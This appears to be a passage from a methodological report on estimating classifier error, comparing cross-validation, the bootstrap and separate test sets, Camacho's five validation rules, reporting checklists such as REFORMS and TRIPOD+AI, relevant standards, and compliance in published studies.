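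Dougherty and colleagues (2010) reviewed methods of estimating a classifier's error when there are few cases and many variables, as in gene-expression studies. How well an estimator works depends on the classification method, the sample size and the distribution of the data, so no estimator is always best. They concluded that researchers should rely on an error estimate from a small sample only with evidence that the estimator works well under similar conditions. Researchers can get such evidence by simulating data that resemble the real data, as Beleites and colleagues did with their spectra.

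Kohavi tested cross-validation and the bootstrap with two algorithms (a decision tree and naive Bayes) on six real data sets and one with random labels, each with more than 500 cases. He drew a small sample from each data set and treated it as if it were all the data available. He then compared the accuracy estimated by cross-validation or the bootstrap with the accuracy on the remaining cases, and repeated this 50 times for each setting.

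Cross-validation with two or five folds underestimated accuracy. With ten folds most estimates were reasonably good, and with twenty they were almost unbiased. Stratification, which keeps the class proportions equal across folds, reduced both bias and variance. On a data set of vehicle outlines, it raised the two-fold estimate by 2.8 percentage points and the five-fold estimate by 1.9. The .632 bootstrap had low variance but overestimated a decision tree's accuracy on the same data by 9.8 points.

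Kohavi recommended ten stratified folds for choosing between models, though the recommendation is often quoted as a general rule for reporting accuracy. When comparing models, a bias of a few points does no harm if it affects them all equally, so low variance matters more. Bias also matters when the accuracy itself is reported. Kohavi also wrote in 1995 that an accuracy estimate usually means little without a confidence interval.

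In *Variance reduction in estimating classification error using sparse datasets*, Beleites, Baumgartner and colleagues (2005) studied the small samples common in biomedical work, using simulated and real data. They found that the variance of an error estimate can be larger than its bias, and recommended the bootstrap or k-fold cross-validation, preferably averaged over several divisions of the data. The 2013 paper reported that neither method had a clear advantage in total uncertainty on spectroscopic data. Eve and colleagues (2026) gave similar advice about repeated splitting and measured how much it helps.

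### A separately sampled test set or cross-validation

Esbensen and Geladi (2010), in *Principles of Proper Validation*, accept only one form of validation, testing on a second data set sampled separately from the first. Their argument comes from the theory of sampling, which covers how to take a small portion of material that represents a much larger lot. Suppose a worker judges a truckload of grain from a scoop off the top, where the lightest kernels collect. The scoop misrepresents the load, and a scoop from another truck will misrepresent that load by a different amount. Esbensen and Geladi call this an inconstant bias, and statistics can't correct it because there is no fixed amount to subtract.

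The offset is systematic within one truckload and random across many, like the error in a titrant that a laboratory mixes every week. Cross-validation divides a single scoop into parts that all share the same offset, so the offset can't be detected from the scores. A second scoop has its own offset, so it tests the model under a change that will also occur in use. Esbensen and Geladi conclude that researchers should stop validating models by resampling one data set, or at least disclose the variance that resampling leaves out. They make a partial exception for models that predict a molecule's properties from its structure.

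Defenders of cross-validation reply that a separate test set is often too small. Holding out cases for testing also leaves fewer for training, which makes the classifier worse. Suppose a team can collect a fixed number of independent cases and expects an accuracy of about 0.90. It can collect them all on one occasion and cross-validate, or collect a quarter of them on a later occasion and use those only for testing. The last column of the table shows how much collecting all the cases on one occasion would have to inflate the cross-validated score before the separate test set gave the smaller typical error.

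| Independent cases in total | Standard error, cross-validation on all | Standard error, separate quarter | Inflation at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.047 | 0.095 | 0.082 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.052 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

The calculation uses the binomial formula for both designs and ignores the smaller training set in the second. It also leaves out differences in difficulty between occasions, which add the same variance to both. With 40 cases, cross-validation is the better choice unless the inflation exceeds eight percentage points. With 10,000 cases, an inflation of half a percentage point is enough to make the separate test set better. Esbensen and Geladi want to avoid a systematic error that the training and test data share, while their opponents want to avoid the random error of a small test set, so part of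 the dispute depends on how much data each side has in mind.

Cross-validation can also remove some of the shared error if the splits follow the structure of the data, as splitting by batch did in the Raman experiment. But if all the cells came from one laboratory, Esbensen and Geladi's objection still applies to any claim about other laboratories.

Their remedy is limited because a second data set adds only one more sampling occasion. Measuring how much accuracy varies between occasions requires data from several of them, just as measuring variation between hospitals requires data from several hospitals.

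Many papers use a single random split, with perhaps 70% of the data for training and 30% for testing. The resulting test set is small, and it isn't independent of the training set because the two share every systematic offset.

A random split can introduce a small bias through the same kind of class imbalance that affects leave-one-out cross-validation. Kohavi illustrates this with 150 iris flowers, 50 from each of three species, and a classifier that always predicts the most common species in its training set. Its true accuracy is one third. If 100 flowers are used for training, the most common species accounts for about 36 of them on average. That leaves only about 14 flowers of that species among the 50 in the test set, so the measured accuracy is about 28%. Stratifying the split prevents this bias, and Camacho also recommends it, citing Raschka's review of model evaluation.

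### Levels of validation

Westad and Marini take a position between the two. They call testing on a representative, independent and sufficiently large test set the most conservative validation, and cross-validation generally the second best. But a test set that is too small or too uniform can predict future errors less well than cross-validation does. Their rule of thumb is to cross-validate when there are fewer than 40 samples, and they cite another work that prefers a test set when there are more than 50. The table above suggests that such thresholds can only be rough, because the right choice also depends on how much error the training and test data share.

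They attach more importance to the level at which the analyst divides the data. They distinguish:

- repeated readings of the same sample on the same instrument
- changes of analyst, instrument or reagent
- sampling site and time
- origin, such as the year, raw material or production batch

Westad and Marini give the example of a model that estimates the organic carbon in soil from its spectrum, using samples from ten sites. People will use the model at other sites, so if an analyst splits the samples at random, a test error close to the training error is not enough to show that the model works. They suggest building it on seven of the sites, cross-validating across those seven to decide how complex the model should be, and then predicting the samples from the other three. The analyst can repeat this with other sets of three.

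In this scheme, cross-validation prevents the analyst from choosing a model that is too complex to work at a new site, and the test set measures how well the chosen model works there. Three test sites still provide little evidence, and Westad and Marini add that even all ten sites may not cover every kind of soil on which the model will be used.

Westad and Marini disagree with Camacho about how to choose the test samples when there is only one split. They prefer algorithms that spread the samples evenly, because random splits of a small data set give very variable results unless the analyst repeats them, in their experience at least 30 times. They acknowledge that the Kennard-Stone algorithm can leave a whole cluster out of the test set. In a set of 654 pharmaceutical tablets whose spectra formed two clusters, it put every tablet from the smaller cluster into the training set. For most purposes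 they recommend Duplex, which puts the two most dissimilar samples into the training set and the next two into the test set, then continues to fill both in turn.

Duplex makes the training and test sets equally diverse, which should reduce the variation between splits. Camacho's objection to systematic selection still applies, however, because nobody selects cases this way when a classifier is used in practice. The test set contains too many extreme samples to represent the population, and the binomial interval no longer has a clear meaning because it assumes random sampling. For a claim about a population, randomly selecting whole patients or sites is easier to defend.

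### Camacho's five rules

Most guidance lists procedures. Camacho instead proposes five general rules, from which analysts can work out a procedure for their own problem:

1. Use independent data for building the model and for evaluating it.
2. Make the test set consistent with the population of interest and with the way people will use the model.
3. Choose an objective performance measure that suits the application.
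4. Always report relevant baselines.
5. Consider both statistical and practical significance when comparing models.

The choice of test data should depend on how the model will be used. If a model is for one hospital, two groups of patients from that hospital may be enough to validate it, but if it is for general use, another laboratory should produce the test data. For a process that changes over time, the gap between the training and test data should be as long as the model will run without an update. For example, a model retrained once a year should be tested on data from up to a year after its training data.

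Camacho illustrates the fourth rule with 20 simulated samples and ten variables unrelated to the quantity to predict. The cross-validated error had a clear minimum for a model with two components, which an analyst could easily mistake for a real finding. But predicting the average value for every sample did no worse. Without that baseline, the analyst could not tell from the error plot that the model is useless.

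For the fifth rule, Camacho compared four versions of a regression method on another 20 simulated samples, repeating nested cross-validation ten times. A version that selects variables performed best in the first repetition, another version in the second, and the plain method without selection in the ninth. Over all ten, two versions did best, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.26). The plain method ran in 1.3 seconds and the others took 17 to 26 seconds, so speed could be a reasonable basis for choosing a version when models need frequent rebuilding. However, all ten repetitions used the same 20 samples, and Camacho warns that variance estimates obtained this way aren't independent.

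Camacho also applies the rules to a procedure he considers very complete, in which Szymańska and colleagues (2012) combined nested cross-validation with permutation tests for classifiers of metabolic measurements. The procedure satisfies the rules on independence and baselines. It can't show whether a classifier will work with other instruments or laboratories, because all the data come from one source. Its two performance measures treat missed cases and false alarms alike, and the original version did not use the variation between repetitions to compare models. He concludes that no validation is flawless and that researchers should report the weaknesses of theirs along with the score.

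Chemists have other recent guidance. Camacho, drawing on a 2023 tutorial by Lopez and colleagues, advises keeping repeated measurements together and leaving the test data out of preprocessing and variable selection. Fearn, Beleites and colleagues published guidelines in 2025 for validating spectral sensors, with a focus on food.

### Checklists in science, medicine and machine learning

Outside chemometrics, much of the guidance consists of checklists for authors. REFORMS (2024), by Kapoor and 18 other researchers from several disciplines, has 32 items for any science that uses machine learning. TRIPOD+AI (2024), by Collins and colleagues, has 27 items for clinical prediction models. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has its own checklist, and this report describes the 2025 version. The table compares these checklists with Camacho's rules.

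| | Camacho | REFORMS | TRIPOD+AI | NeurIPS checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Uncertainty or significance | Yes | Yes | Error bars, or a reason for leaving them out |
| Independent cases | Independent test data | Report dependence between training and test cases | Justify the sample size | No specific item |
| Grouped splits | Keep repeated measurements together | Explain how the split deals with dependence | Describe any split | Describe the split |
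| External data | If the claim extends to other laboratories or batches | Give evidence that the findings hold elsewhere | Not required | Not required |
| Label quality | Warns about label errors | Define the outcome variable | Say how the outcome was assessed, and by whom if it needs judgement | No specific item |
| Stated limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Status | Advice | Advice, unless a journal adopts it | Advice, unless a journal adopts it | Compulsory to complete |

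All four ask for some measure of random uncertainty and a statement of limits. They differ more on systematic errors. REFORMS covers these most fully, including the population the claim is about, in line with NIST's advice to name the target of a score. The NeurIPS checklist asks authors to say which source of variation their error bars reflect, such as the split or the starting weights. This is useful because error bars from five random seeds can look the same on a chart as error bars from 500 test cases.

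TRIPOD+AI is a reporting guideline, and much of the content of the other checklists also concerns disclosure. A paper could fully describe a random split of repeated measurements, comply with the item on splits, and still report an accuracy that is far too high. The description helps readers judge the result, but a completed checklist is not evidence that the bias is small.

### What is binding

Researchers can ignore most of this guidance without formal consequences. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which Camacho lists among the main official documents on validation, is voluntary. NeurIPS rejects papers that leave out its checklist, but authors may answer "no" to an item if they give a reason. Medical journals can make TRIPOD+AI a condition of publication.

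Technical standards become binding when a contract or a regulator refers to them. ASTM E2617, the *Standard Practice for Validation of Empirically Derived Multivariate Calibrations*, is written partly for buyers of measurement systems, who can use it to specify the validation that the seller must carry out. It covers models that predict categories as well as quantities. Validation under the standard tests how well a model agrees with an accepted reference method, and the buyer still has to check that method separately.

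ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) deals directly with classifiers. Camacho describes its purpose as making claims about classification performance relevant, legitimate and extensible. Its use is voluntary, and as a technical specification it has less standing than a full international standard.

Camacho notes that the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, makes validation part of the conformity assessment instead of merely good practice. For systems it classes as high-risk, the Act requires test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. These requirements concern systematic error more than random error. The Act does not prescribe a confidence interval, a number of independent cases or a way of splitting the data, so providers and assessors must take these details from standards and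 guidelines.

### Compliance in published studies

The reviews of published work cover different fields and count different things, so they can't be combined into one compliance rate. The largest counts come from healthcare, where Kolasa and colleagues (2024), cited by Eve and colleagues, analyzed 220 systematic reviews covering 10,963 machine learning studies. Fewer than 14% of the studies reportedly used cross-validation. This is weak evidence of bad practice, because a study without cross-validation may have used a large separate test set, which Esbensen and Geladi would prefer. The figure also depends on what the reviewers chose to record.

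Roberts and colleagues (2021) assessed the quality of studies of machine learning models that diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. Of the 415 papers left after an initial screening, only 62 passed a further screening for quality. Most of those 62 still had a high risk of bias, and Eve and colleagues note that validation on a single held-out set was one of the three main causes. Roberts and colleagues concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use. Researchers wrote these papers quickly in an emergency, so the record in other areas of medical imaging may be better.

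In chemometrics, Ezenarro and Schorn-García (2025) systematically reviewed how researchers validate linear models for near-infrared analysis of food. Camacho cites their review and the tutorial by Lopez and colleagues when he calls selecting variables before splitting the data a widespread bad practice. Ambroise and McLachlan had measured the effect of this practice more than 20 years earlier.

Small data sets make these failures more serious. Eve and colleagues report that more than half of the most-used 20% of data sets on OpenML, a public machine learning repository, have fewer than 1,000 cases. Holding out 20% of such a data set leaves fewer than 200 cases for testing, and at an accuracy of 0.90 the standard error is then more than two percentage points. Small data sets can also be very influential. PubMedQA, a test of answering questions from medical abstracts, has 1,000 expert-labelled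 questions and has been cited more than 2,500 times.

The computation and time required explain part of the gap between guidance and practice. Repeated cross-validation means training a model many times, which is demanding for large neural networks, and collecting a second data set from another hospital can take years. But these demands don't explain why so few papers give a confidence interval, because a basic one for accuracy can be calculated from just the number of test cases and the number correct.
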